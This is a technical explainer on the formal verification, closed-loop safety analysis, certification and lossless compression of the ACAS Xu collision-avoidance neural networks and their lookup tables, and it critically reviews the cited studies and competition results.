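The number of competitors has grown too. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and 13 tools took part in 2026. Engineers can now run the ACAS Xu checks from a packaged MATLAB example, MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

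Verifiers can handle much larger networks if the input region is small enough. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Each property concerned small changes to a single image. The verifier solved 80% of 200 tasks on two other image classifiers, with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and 38 of 60 tasks in a set that the organizers chose for difficulty.

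The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how hard a property is to prove. One benchmark uses networks rewritten to compute the same function with more undecided units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

### What else a proof costs

For the ACAS Xu properties, computer time is no longer the main obstacle. Someone still has to write the properties, and the ten above cover much less than their short descriptions suggest. Katz and colleagues summarize property 6 as "if the intruder is sufficiently far away, the network advises COC", meaning clear of conflict. But the property's input region fixes the intruder's heading to within 0.3 degrees, less than a thousandth of the possible headings. Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of a network's input space. The share covered doesn't measure safety, because most of that space is uneventful, but ten properties are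 clearly far from a full specification.

The 47 counterexamples from 2026 are not necessarily dangerous faults, because the original tables also break four of the ten properties. Judging by the order of the tasks, 39 of them violate property 2, which Katz and colleagues had already found too strict. Another six violate properties 3 and 4 on the three networks that the 2017 tests left out. Those networks handle encounters with at least 60 seconds until loss of vertical separation, where "clear of conflict" may well be right.

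*Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables* (2021) argues that networks cannot be certified for aircraft unless engineers can exhaustively verify that they are safe. Yet six of the ten properties each apply to only one of the 45 networks. Running all ten on every network would take 450 checks, probably less than an hour of computing at 2026 speeds. But someone would first have to rewrite many of the properties for each network, because the right advisory depends on the previous advisory and the time until loss of vertical separation.

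Rounding errors can invalidate a proof. If a small error makes a case that violates the property appear to satisfy it, the solver discards a real counterexample. Exact arithmetic would prevent this, but Katz and colleagues say that it is usually at least ten times slower. Their solver, Reluplex, instead measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded 0.000001. They acknowledge that this increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness. Not all newer tools have solved the problem. PyRAT's developers, for example, claim floating-point soundness on ordinary processors but not on graphics processors.

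A small discrepancy in the published results may be an example. Reluplex reported that 35 of 36 networks violate property 2. In the 2026 results, again going by the order of the tasks, 34 of the same 36 violate it, and several tools prove it for the other two. Rounding could explain the difference, but so could a misprint or a slightly different encoding of the property.

The solver may have bugs. A counterexample is easy to confirm by running the network on it, but accepting a "proved" verdict usually means trusting thousands of lines of code. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect. The worst had 955, partly because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, had one. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

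A perfect score would not establish that a tool's proofs are valid. SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the extremes and reports "proved" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as unsound, but 115 of them still earned full marks on ACAS Xu because the properties were true. Having every solver output a proof that a small independent program can check would be a better safeguard, but Ladner and colleagues still describe this as a longer-term goal.

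Finally, every property must be proved again after the network is retrained. The counterexample to property 8 showed that the network disagreed with the table, and Katz and colleagues planned to correct this by retraining. Correcting one entry in a table leaves the others unchanged, but retraining can change every weight, so fixing property 8 could break property 3, and none of the earlier proofs would carry over. Repeating the computation would have taken days in 2017 and takes minutes now, though any property that depends on a particular score, such as property 1, may also need revision.

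### Why collisions remain possible

A network could satisfy every property on such a list and still steer an aircraft into a collision, because the properties are all open-loop.

In Property 3, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, even a strong turn moves the ownship only about 22 feet sideways. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they will pass within 500 feet of each other whatever the network advises. Proving the property rules out an absurd answer, but it doesn't show that the system avoids collisions, because the property applies too late in the encounter.

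The ownship has more time in the situation Property 4 covers, because it is overtaking a slower intruder. But the property requires only that the network advise some turn. A network that alternated between advising left and right every second would satisfy it, and the ownship would still fly almost straight towards the intruder.

Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, simulated whole encounters with the public networks, assuming perfect sensors and immediate obedience to advisories. When the aircraft are at the same altitude, the system switches among only five of the 45 networks, and all five satisfy properties 1, 3 and 4. With random positions, headings and speeds and an intruder flying straight, a million simulations produced eight collisions. When the intruder turned constantly, there were between 411 and 599 collisions per million simulations, depending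 on the turn. These figures are based on reading the published rates as percentages, as the column headings label them. The caption labels them collisions per million runs, but that would mean fractions of a collision in a million runs.

Many random encounters involve aircraft that would never have come close, so a low collision rate is not very reassuring. Directed searches find collisions much faster. Proving that no collision can happen is harder, because the solver has to track every possible position through repeated advisories and switches between networks. Sheikhi and Bak judged in 2023 that existing tools could not do this for the full range of encounters. They noted that rounding the network's inputs makes verification scale better, although it may not work for systems with more inputs.

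## Rounding the inputs so that every case can be run

A solver has to analyze a network's individual units because the network accepts infinitely many inputs. If the software rounds every measurement to a fixed grid before the network runs, it can receive only finitely many inputs, and a program can run the network on each of them. Jia and Rinard (2021) proposed this for ACAS Xu in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*.

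### A table in compressed form

The rounded network computes f(q(x)), where f is the original network and q rounds the input x to the nearest grid point. On an evenly spaced grid that starts at b with steps of s, q(x) = s × round((x − b)/s) + b. In the braking example, distances start at 2 and go up in steps of 2, so a distance of 4.4 becomes 2 × round(1.2) + 2 = 4.

To check a property, a program lists every grid point that some input in the stated region rounds to. It then runs the network on each point and compares the output with the requirement. If every point passes, the property holds for every input in the region. Any point that fails is a counterexample. The list can include points outside the region. For example, if a property covers distances up to 7.5, the program also has to check the grid point at 8, because 7.5 rounds to 8.

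A network whose inputs are rounded to grid points is in effect a nearest-neighbour lookup table, except that the system computes each entry when it needs it. Storing five four-byte scores for every point on Jia and Rinard's grid would take about 17 megabytes, while the weights of their smaller network take about 43 kilobytes.

Because the program only runs the network and doesn't analyze its structure, the time for a check is the number of grid points multiplied by the time for one run. A larger network takes longer per run, but the number of cases stays the same. The check also works with any type of layer. Jia and Rinard give the example of continuous-depth networks, which most solvers cannot handle without substantial new work. One pass over the grid can check any number of properties.

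This approach can also remove the floating-point problem. Solvers usually model idealized arithmetic, whereas enumeration can run the real flight software on the flight computer, so the recorded outputs include any rounding errors. A check on a workstation has this advantage only if the workstation reproduces the flight computer's arithmetic exactly. The check is feasible even on slow hardware. Boniol and colleagues measured an average of 514 microseconds per evaluation on a small embedded board, and at that speed evaluating all 120 million grid points of the older ACAS Xu table would take about 17 hours.

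### Speed and accuracy

Jia and Rinard had to train their own networks because the developers of the ACAS Xu networks could not release the training data for regulatory reasons. They started from HorizontalCAS, a simplified open-source system that Julian and Kochenderfer published in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). The published version fixed both aircraft speeds, and Jia and Rinard instead used four speeds for each aircraft. With 32 distances and 41 values for each of the two angles, this gave 860,672 grid points for each network.

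They compared enumeration with ReluVal on property 9, which requires a strong left turn. ReluVal is a solver that computes bounds on a network's output and splits the input region when the bounds are too loose.

| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 5 layers of 50 units | 7 layers of 100 units |
| Same advisory as the table | 96.87% | 98.54% |
| ReluVal on property 9 | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
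| Enumeration, 60 points for property 9 | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Enumeration, all 860,672 points | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

Jia and Rinard report a speed-up of tens of thousands of times, but only for the large network and a property that covers very few grid points. On the small network, the speed-up for the same property is about 300 times. The growth in run time with network size is a more useful result. ReluVal took 275 times as long on the larger network as on the small one, while full enumeration took only 2.3 times as long. Solvers have improved a great deal since then, so the main advantage of enumeration for networks of this size is now its exactness.

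The count of 60 points seems slightly too low. Property 9 covers angles to the intruder from −0.4 to −0.14 radians, and the grid angles are about 0.157 apart. A count of 60 allows for only the two grid angles inside that region, but an angle of −0.4 rounds to a third, −0.471, which lies outside it. Including the third would raise the count to 90. The mistake would be easy to fix, and the full pass over the grid avoids it.

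Rounding causes no loss of accuracy at the grid points, because they round to themselves. The small network still gives the wrong advisory at about 27,000 of them, but it made these copying errors before rounding was added. Jia and Rinard did not measure the loss between grid points and instead rely on simulations by Julian and colleagues, in which a table with nearest-neighbour lookup performed acceptably. This evidence is indirect, because the grid in those simulations had about three times as many points per network.

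Rounding also removes the smoothness that may have helped networks outperform the table. The linear unit in the braking example would make the same mistakes as the table if its inputs were rounded to the table's grid. A finer grid would recover some of the benefit, because the network can compute scores at points that are not in the table. Doubling the number of values for all five inputs would give about 27.5 million points, which the small network could process in roughly 12 seconds. With many more inputs, the grid would become too large to run in full.

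The guarantee also requires the flight software to round its inputs. Christensen and colleagues distinguish between agreement at grid points and agreement over continuous regions. If engineers check a network only at grid points and then run it on unrounded measurements, they have proved nothing about its behaviour between those points.

### Working backwards from a collision

Jia and Rinard used rounding only for open-loop properties. Bak and Tran extended it to the closed loop by rounding the aircraft's relative position, heading and speeds instead of the distance and angles that the network receives. In these coordinates, one second of flight under a fixed advisory is a linear transformation, which a program can reverse exactly. Bak and Tran searched backwards from collisions because most encounters never come close to one.

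The search has four steps:

1. Divide all possible near mid-air collisions into small sets. Only relative positions matter, so the intruder can always be at the origin, flying east.
2. For each set, reverse one second of flight under the advisory then in force.
3. Find every rounded state that overlaps the result, and run the network on it for each of the five advisories that could have come before. Discard the states where the network would have chosen a different advisory, because they could not have led to this collision.
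4. Repeat from the states that are left. If none are left, the collision is unreachable. If one of them is more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, where the system is not yet active, the search has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision.

Suppose a weak right turn lasting one second leads to a collision. The program calculates the position before the turn and runs the network there. If the network advises a strong left turn instead, this path to the collision is impossible.

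Bak and Tran began with cells of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. This gives 4 positions, 11 ownship speeds, 12 intruder speeds, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories and 2 vertical situations (the aircraft stay at the same altitude or converge vertically). These combine to make 1,267,200 sets of collisions.

Whenever the search finds a collision, the program replays the encounter without rounding. If the aircraft miss each other, it halves one of the cell sizes and searches again. Bak and Tran prove that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the unrounded one. A collision that also occurs without rounding is a fault in the original networks, but a proof of safety applies only to an aircraft that rounds the inputs in flight.

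### Real collisions and a narrow proof

The coarsest grid was enough to find real collisions when the system used the unrounded networks, even though the assumptions all favoured the system. Finding them usually took less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors.

The most worrying encounter is a tail chase. The ownship flies at 114 feet per second, and the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100. According to the starting positions in the paper, they would pass about 4,250 feet apart if both flew straight. But when the intruder is about 54,500 feet away, the system starts advising right turns. It continues for almost a minute, turning the ownship nearly 90 degrees, into the intruder's path, and the separation falls to 254 feet. Bak and Tran note that the usual safety measure, which compares the number of near-collisions with and without the system, can hide such cases, because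 a system can prevent many collisions overall and still cause some.

In another encounter, the advisory changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder passes directly behind the ownship. At that moment, the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles are the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range, and nothing forces the network to give similar outputs for both. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause.

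Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for fast ownships only. They succeeded for speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They halved the position and speed cells, which gave 3.7 million cases, and the proof took about 32 minutes. They found another real collision at 964 feet per second, although the final separation of 498.5 feet was only just under the 500-foot limit.

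This proof has little practical value for most unmanned aircraft, since 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, faster than an airliner cruises. It also checks the separation only once per second. Two aircraft flying head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, get 2,400 feet closer in that time, so they could cross the whole 1,000-foot-wide collision zone between checks. Bak and Tran say that existing techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time. The collisions they found are valid without that extension, because the aircraft are too close at the moment of the check.

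### Comparison with simulation and with an earlier proof

Bak and Tran also ran 150 million random encounters for each of the two vertical situations. With both aircraft at the same altitude, they found about 11 collisions per million encounters, close to the eight per million that Sheikhi and Bak later reported. But the random encounters missed the more extreme collisions, as the speeds (in feet per second) below show.

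| Collisions found | Random simulation | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest ownship, same altitude | 452 | 882 |
| Fastest ownship, converging vertically | 343 | 964 |
| Slowest intruder, same altitude | 928 | 390 |

An engineer who had only the simulations might wrongly conclude that an ownship flying faster than 500 feet per second was safe. Simulation does have the advantage of estimating how often collisions happen, whereas the backward search shows only whether they can happen.

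Julian and Kochenderfer had already proved a closed-loop property for HorizontalCAS in 2019, with the ownship at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. They divided the possible inputs into 74.1 million cells and used ReluVal to find every advisory that each of 40 small networks could give anywhere in each cell. This took 14.8 billion queries and 227 CPU-hours. They then worked forwards, tracking which cells the aircraft could reach from one second to the next, assuming any of the possible advisories might occur. The aircraft always stayed at least 1,046 feet apart.

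Bak and Tran applied their own method to the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same two speeds and proved safety in 60.6 seconds. The two times are not directly comparable. If all 128 virtual processors were busy, the proof took about 2.2 CPU-hours, so the reduction in computing time is closer to 100-fold than to the 13,000-fold calculated from the raw times.

The earlier proof also establishes more, because it covers the unrounded networks and can allow for imprecise flying. After Julian and Kochenderfer retrained their networks to alert more readily, they could prove safety even when turn rates were off by up to 0.2 degrees per second. But their method includes some movements that cannot happen, so when it fails to prove safety, no one can tell whether the collision it found is possible. It failed in this way on the original HorizontalCAS networks as soon as the turn rates varied slightly.

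### Would the table have collided too?

Bak and Tran tested networks from an early prototype and did not test the table that those networks approximate. Their results therefore cannot show whether compression caused the collisions.

The encounter in which the angle jumps suggests that it sometimes did. A table should hold the same scores at −180 and 180 degrees, because both describe the same encounter. But the table may also lead to collisions, because dynamic programming minimizes the average cost and so may accept a very small probability of collision in return for fewer unnecessary alerts. Julian and Kochenderfer point out that a safety proof has to rule out every collision, however unlikely. A table that minimizes the average cost could therefore still fail such a test. For their own proof, they had to assume that aircraft fly more predictably than the model behind the table assumed.

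Replaying the published collisions with the table in place of the networks would be a quick way to find out, if the developers could release the right version. The backward search could also run on a table, since it only requires the system's advisory in each state.

No one appears to have published an exhaustive closed-loop analysis of the horizontal tables; the exact checks by Boniol and colleagues are open-loop. According to the 2025 survey by Katz and colleagues, developers validate the ACAS X family through large simulations, flight tests and adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely failures. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that simulation and stress testing provide no guarantees.

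The closest closed-loop evidence for a table of this kind is a simulation of ACAS sXu, a version for small drones. *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems* (Romani de Oliveira, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2023) simulated 122,416 traffic patterns, each with four aircraft at the same altitude. In 4.1% of them, at least two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, which is four times the near-collision distance. The aircraft were also trying to return to their routes after each manoeuvre, a task the table isn't meant to handle. The result shows that a table-based system can lose separation in crowded airspace, but not that it causes collisions between two aircraft.

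Formal proofs have gone further for vertical advisories. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) describes earlier work that proved models of ACAS X safe under stated assumptions, for example about the pilot's reaction time. Those proofs rely on a formula for the region in which a given advisory is safe. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) proves safety without assuming advance knowledge of the intruder's manoeuvres. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses such proofs to check whether neural networks for vertical collision avoidance remain safe over unlimited time. Because the proofs show that staying within the safe region prevents collisions, the check doesn't have to simulate flight. For a table with nearest-neighbour lookup, it would only have to confirm that each entry's advisory is safe for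 every state that rounds to that entry.

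## Pairing the network with a table of its errors

The smaller of the two networks that Jia and Rinard checked gave the wrong advisory at about 27,000 grid points. Running a network on every grid point produces a complete list of such errors, so engineers can store the right advisory for each one and let it override the network. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* introduced this stored list, called a safety net, for ACAS Xu in 2021.

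In its simplest form, the method has four steps:

1. Run the network on every grid point of the reference table.
2. Compare the network's advisory with the table's.
3. Wherever they differ, store the grid point and the table's advisory.
4. In flight, round the measurements to the nearest grid point and look for it in the stored list. If it is there, issue the stored advisory. If not, run the network.

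Suppose the braking rule has one exception, and the car should coast at a speed of 8 and a distance of 6. The single linear unit brakes there, so it is wrong in one cell out of 100. One stored entry corrects that cell, and the unit handles the other 99. The software has to check the list of stored entries first because nothing in a network's output shows whether that output is wrong.

The guarantee holds however inaccurate the network is. If the network always output "clear of conflict", the list would contain every state where the table's advisory is a turn, and the combined system would still match the table. Christensen and colleagues point out that even the worst network they trained could be certified this way. The network therefore adds nothing to the safety argument, and the only reason to include it is to save memory.

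The network has to give the same outputs in flight as when the engineers built the list. If its top two scores are nearly tied at some grid point, a processor that rounds differently could change the advisory there, and the list would have no entry to correct it.

### Agreement across whole boxes

The 2021 paper checked the network across whole boxes of the input space, each bounded by neighbouring grid values, rather than at single grid points. The network passes if every advisory it gives within a box is one the table gives at some corner of that box.

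In the braking example, consider the box with speeds from 7 to 8 and distances from 4 to 6. Without the exception, the table has "brake" at all four corners, so the network has to brake throughout the box. The box with speeds from 2 to 3 and the same distances has "brake" at one corner and "coast" at the other three, so either output is acceptable anywhere inside. This is reasonable, because the table does not specify where between the corners the output should change. It is also lenient, because if a box had a strong left turn at one corner and a strong right at another, the network could give either anywhere inside. In the ACAS Xu tables, 87% of the boxes had a single permitted advisory.

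A box contains infinitely many inputs, so this check needs a solver. DeepPoly, which computes bounds on a network's outputs, ran first. It is sound but incomplete, so the boxes it could not settle went to two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet. Any box that failed the check went into the safety net. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes for each set of networks, and the exact solvers took between 48 and 63 hours.

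Because of the extra work, a network that passes the check on whole boxes can run on unrounded measurements, so it keeps the smoothness between grid points that may have helped earlier networks outperform the table. Christensen and colleagues check only the grid points, so their system has to round its inputs. They leave extending the check to continuous regions for future work.

The 2021 study covered only a small part of the problem. It set the time until loss of vertical separation to zero and fixed the speeds at 438 feet per second for the ownship and 414 for the intruder, which left 304,000 boxes. The study argues that these speeds are the worst case "most of the time", but many of the collisions that Bak and Tran found involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, such as 114 and 1,100 feet per second. With 12 grid values for each speed, as in the 2020 tables, there are 11 × 11 = 121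 combinations of speed intervals, which gives about 36.8 million boxes. (The paper prints a number a thousand times larger, probably by mistake.) At the same rate per box, the exact solvers would need at least 5,800 hours, although solvers have become much faster since 2021.

Christensen and colleagues summarize the results for the two best designs as follows:

| Network design | Agreement with the table | Networks | Stored extract |
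|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of equal width | 95.4% | 122 MB | 162 kB |
| Layers of decreasing width | 95.8% | 218 MB | 39 kB |

The network sizes in these figures are almost certainly too large, which is why the safety net seems to take up almost no space compared with the networks. The first design has six hidden layers of 50 units, or about 13,300 weights and biases, which take up 53 kilobytes at four bytes each. It would take 2,300 such networks to fill 122 megabytes, but the ACAS Xu design uses only 45, which would take up about 2.4 megabytes. *CertifAI chair* (Pagetti, 2023), a presentation by one of the paper's authors, gives a similar figure of 3 megabytes for the 45 networks.

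This study needs five networks, one per previous advisory, which would take about 270 kilobytes in total. An extract of 162 kilobytes is more than half of that. But the 2021 paper gives about 4 kilobytes for the list of failed boxes, so the real ratio is unclear.

The paper also reports a test of the public ACAS Xu networks, whose list of failed boxes took 974 kilobytes. At 24 bytes per box, that is about 40,600 boxes, or 13% of the total. The networks trained for the study failed on fewer than 200 boxes, if the 4-kilobyte figure is right. This gap is further evidence that the public networks copy an older version of the logic.

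### Agreement at every grid point

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for HorizontalCAS and its vertical counterpart, VerticalCAS. HorizontalCAS uses 40 networks, one for each combination of eight times and five previous advisories, and each network covers 53,792 grid points. VerticalCAS has nine climb-or-descend advisories and nine networks. Each of its networks covers 4,053,465 grid points.

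They first tried designs with 2 to 7 hidden layers, 25 to 200 units per layer, and three kinds of unit. They trained each design five times for every network. ReLU networks with 3 to 5 hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units each gave the best results. Wider layers gave less consistent results and did not reduce the typical number of errors.

The training target mattered more. Some networks learned all the scores, as in the original ACAS Xu work, while others learned only to output one for the best advisory and zero for the rest (one-hot encoding). In the vertical system, one-hot encoding reduced the typical share of errors at least tenfold, particularly in small networks. The 2021 study found the opposite, but it tried one-hot encoding on only one network design, which was intended for learning scores.

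The final horizontal networks were correct at 99.65% of grid points on average, and the vertical ones at 97.77%. The vertical networks' error rate is therefore about six times higher, yet in the paper's design study they typically had 10 to 100 times fewer errors than the horizontal ones. One or two bad networks could explain this discrepancy. If one of the nine vertical networks were wrong at 20% of its points and the other eight were almost perfect, the average error rate would be about 2.2%, while the median would be close to zero. Replacing the worst network would then make the safety net much smaller.

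For the horizontal system, Christensen and colleagues suspect that the jump in angle between −180 and 180 degrees causes errors in the network. Bak and Tran had also linked this jump to a collision. Christensen and colleagues suggest giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle, which do not jump. A safety net corrects the wrong advisories near the jump with either kind of input, but it has to store every one of them.

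On a desktop processor, the combined system took 20 microseconds per advisory for the horizontal logic and 46 for the vertical. That is fast enough for hundreds of evaluations per second, but avionics processors are much slower. Networks ran about 320 times slower on the embedded board that Boniol and colleagues tested than on their desktop computer. If the horizontal system slowed by the same factor, 300 evaluations would take about two seconds. Optimized flight software would probably run faster than this research code, but only a test on suitable hardware can show whether it would be fast enough.

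### Does the combination save memory?

Christensen and colleagues report total sizes of 4.76 MiB for the horizontal system and 222.83 MiB for the vertical one. (One MiB is 1,048,576 bytes, about 5% more than a megabyte.) They compare both with a table of at least 4 GiB, which makes the horizontal system about 860 times smaller and the vertical one 18 times smaller.

This comparison is misleading because the 4 GiB table is for the full ACAS Xu. That table covers many combinations of aircraft speeds and stores a score for every advisory, whereas HorizontalCAS fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second and its safety net returns only the advisory. A fair comparison would use a plain table of advisories for the same states, at one byte per advisory. The horizontal system has 40 × 53,792 states, or about 2.15 million, so its table would take about 2.2 megabytes. The vertical system has 9 × 4,053,465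 states, or about 36.5 million, so its table would take about 36.5 megabytes.

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Stored errors | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| **Safety net and networks** | **4.76 MiB** | **222.83 MiB** |
| Plain table, one byte per advisory | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |
| Plain table, three or four bits per advisory | 0.77 MiB | 17.4 MiB |
| Plain table of all scores, four bytes each | 41 MiB | 1,252 MiB |

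The safety net takes more memory than the table it is meant to compress, more than twice as much for the horizontal system and more than six times as much for the vertical one. The plain table would also match the reference exactly, with no training and no list of exceptions, so it would be the better choice for anyone who needed only these two systems.

The vertical result is mainly due to wasteful storage. The software uses about 280 bytes for each stored error because it keeps the errors in a general-purpose search structure. Christensen and colleagues note that 17 bytes would be enough, with four for each of the four inputs and one for the advisory. They estimate that this would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the one-byte table but slightly larger than a table with four bits per advisory.

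They also mention identifying a grid point by its position in the table instead of its coordinates, but do not estimate the saving. Each vertical network covers about 4 million points, so a position fits in 22 bits, and the advisory takes four more. The roughly 800,000 stored errors would then take about 2.5 MiB and the whole system about 4 MiB, less than a quarter of the size of the smallest plain table.

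The horizontal system's networks alone are larger than the plain table, so storing the errors more compactly would not make the system smaller than the table. It would need smaller networks, even if they made more errors. When each stored error takes up 210 bytes, as in the horizontal system, an extra kilobyte of weights saves space if it removes at least five errors. At 13 bytes per error, which is enough for three inputs and an advisory, it has to remove nearly 80. The design study looked for networks with few errors, so it may have favoured networks larger than those that would minimise total storage.

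The comparison would change if the scores had to be kept, as they do in ACAS Xu. A full table of scores would take 41 MiB for the horizontal system and 1,252 MiB for the vertical one, which leaves far more room for compression. But the final networks in this study cannot supply scores, because they learned only which advisory is best. Networks trained on scores could supply approximate ones, but they would make more errors and need a longer list of them.

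Even then, the safety net would guarantee the best advisory only when the aircraft's state is known. Suppose, with invented figures, that the aircraft is equally likely to be in either of two states. The table scores left at 10 and right at 9 in the first state, and left at 5 and right at 5.5 in the second, so left has the better average, 7.5 against 7.25. A network that scores left at 9.5 and right at 9.4 in the first state, and matches the table in the second, favors the same advisory as the table in each, so the list would contain neither state. Yet the network's averages are 7.25 for left and 7.45 for right, so the aircraft would turn right. To rule this out, engineers would have to limit the error in every score and store each state that exceeded the limit, which neither study does.

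### Scaling up to the real tables

Christensen and colleagues warn that a safety net for the real system would be considerably larger than theirs, and that readers should not use their results to predict its size. They estimate that covering the full range of flight conditions for ACAS Xu would take about 1.2 billion states per network, at spacings similar to those in the open-source tables.

The actual tables are coarser than that. The 2020 version has about 9 million states for each combination of time and previous advisory. A plain table of all 449 million advisories would take 449 megabytes at one byte each, or 168 megabytes at three bits each. Either would fit in a flight computer with 512 megabytes of memory, though the one-byte table would leave little room for anything else.

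If networks could match 98% of the 2020 tables, the safety net would have about 9 million entries. With 24 bits for each position and three for each advisory, it would take about 30 megabytes, plus a few for the networks. That is roughly a fifth of the smallest plain table, so a safety net may well be worthwhile at full scale even though it was not for the small demonstration. The 98% is an assumption based on the networks that Julian and colleagues trained on an earlier table, and no one has published a safety net for the whole current table. Binary decision diagrams are a strong alternative, since they store the same advisories exactly in under 3 megabytes per previous advisory.

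### What the regulator asks for

Engineers usually test a neural network on examples that it did not see in training, and then estimate how well it will do on others. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants more than a good test score. Its concept paper on machine learning sets out objectives for anyone seeking approval, and Christensen and colleagues single out three of them:

- **LM-04** asks for measurable limits on how much worse the network may do on new inputs than on the data used to develop it. The concept paper acknowledges that the limits available from statistical theory are often too loose to be useful for large networks.
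- **LM-10** asks the applicant to verify the trained network against its requirements.
- **IMP-11** asks for the same verification once the network is part of the system that will run it.

An exhaustive sweep meets the first objective. Because inputs are rounded, the sweep covers every input the network can receive in operation, and the safety net corrects all of the network's errors. The gap between development and operation is therefore zero, and showing this requires no statistics. Measurements outside the grid's range still need a separate check, because rounding would silently treat them as the nearest permitted state.

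The second objective depends on a complete set of requirements. For ACAS Xu, the published tables are part of the standard, so the 2021 paper treats them as the requirements. Every grid point is then a test with a known correct answer. The paper contrasts this with the ten properties in the Reluplex study, which have no explicit link to the standard and which it describes as insufficient for certification.

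The third objective applies to the installed system, so the engineers would have to repeat the sweep on the flight hardware or show that their workstation gives identical results.

Agreement with the table is also only part of the case for approval. The 2021 paper sets out an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about a system to evidence. It has 120 elements and calls for simulations that compare the new design with the original table. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) develops the argument further, following a draft industry standard for machine learning in aviation. None of this shows that the table itself is safe, and a safety net reproduces the table's mistakes along with its good decisions.

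The rules are still changing. The objectives above come from Issue 02 of the concept paper (2024), which EASA says is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03, which adds coverage of techniques such as reinforcement learning and of systems that operate without a person present. Consultation closed on August 12, 2026, and EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* still calls the document a proposal.

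The proposal keeps the substance of the two verification objectives but splits LM-04 in two. The first part requires limits on the network's errors before testing, and the second requires the applicant to confirm those limits afterwards. Christensen and colleagues argue that the sweep satisfies the second part by construction. They concede that statistical theory is still too weak to satisfy the first part for large networks, so a safety net may not meet every objective in the new version.

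Binding rules are further off. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA published its first formal proposal in November 2025 and closed comments in March 2026. As of September, the agency had not published its responses to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

The method also needs a correct answer for every grid point, which few machine-learning systems have. Pagetti (2022), in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, calls ACAS Xu the "simplest situation" for this reason. The same group worked on recognizing railway signals in camera images. No table lists the correct answer for every possible image, so the group turned to the quality of the training data and to statistical guarantees.

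## Compressing the table without changing any decision

A safety net keeps a network and stores its mistakes. Engineers can also leave out the network and compress the table itself.

### Rounding, sharing and folding

The simplest way to shrink the table is to store each score in two bytes instead of four, a format called half precision. Kochenderfer and Monath (2013), in *Compression of Optimal Value Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, did this for a 534-megabyte collision-avoidance table and then removed repetition. They sorted each state's scores into a block and kept a separate list of which score belongs to which advisory. A state where climbing scores 5 and descending scores 2 can then share a block with a state where climbing scores 2 and descending scores 5. In simulation, the compression had a negligible effect on safety.

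LZMA, a general-purpose compression method, made the table even smaller. But a program cannot read single entries from an LZMA-compressed table in real time, and a collision-avoidance system has to look up arbitrary states every second.

Julian and colleagues report that neither this method nor origami compression could shrink the horizontal ACAS Xu tables enough, and that origami slowed lookups by about 30%. The methods are also not strictly lossless. Half precision can turn two nearly equal scores into a tie, and even the most faithful origami table changed a few advisories.

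Boniol and colleagues gave up the scores instead. They store only the best advisory for each state, but they store it exactly.

### How a binary decision diagram works

A binary decision diagram (BDD) stores a yes-or-no function of bits as a graph of tests. Take a function of three bits that gives 1 when y is 1 and at least one of x and z is 1. Testing x, then z, then y produces this tree, where each left branch means 0 and each right branch means 1:

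```
            x
         /     \
       z         z
      / \       / \
     y   y     y   y
    / \ / \   / \ / \
    0 0 0 1   0 1 0 1
```

The tree has seven tests. We can shrink it by removing any test whose branches both lead to the same place and by keeping only one copy of any repeated part.

1. The leftmost y test gives 0 either way, so remove it.
2. The other three y tests are identical, so keep one.
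3. Both branches of the right-hand z test now lead to that one y test, so remove the z test.

Three tests are left. If x is 1, the next test is y. If x is 0, the next test is z, and the output is 0 if z is 0. Otherwise, this branch leads to the same y test. Ordinary decision trees cannot share tests between branches, which *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (2025) identifies as their main disadvantage compared with BDDs.

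The order of the tests affects the diagram's size. In the order x, y, z, the same rules leave four tests instead of three. The difference can be much greater for larger functions. Suppose there are ten pairs of switches, and the output is 1 if both switches in any pair are on. Testing the switches pair by pair takes 20 tests. Testing the first switch of every pair, then every second switch, takes 2,046, because the diagram needs a separate branch for each combination of the first ten.

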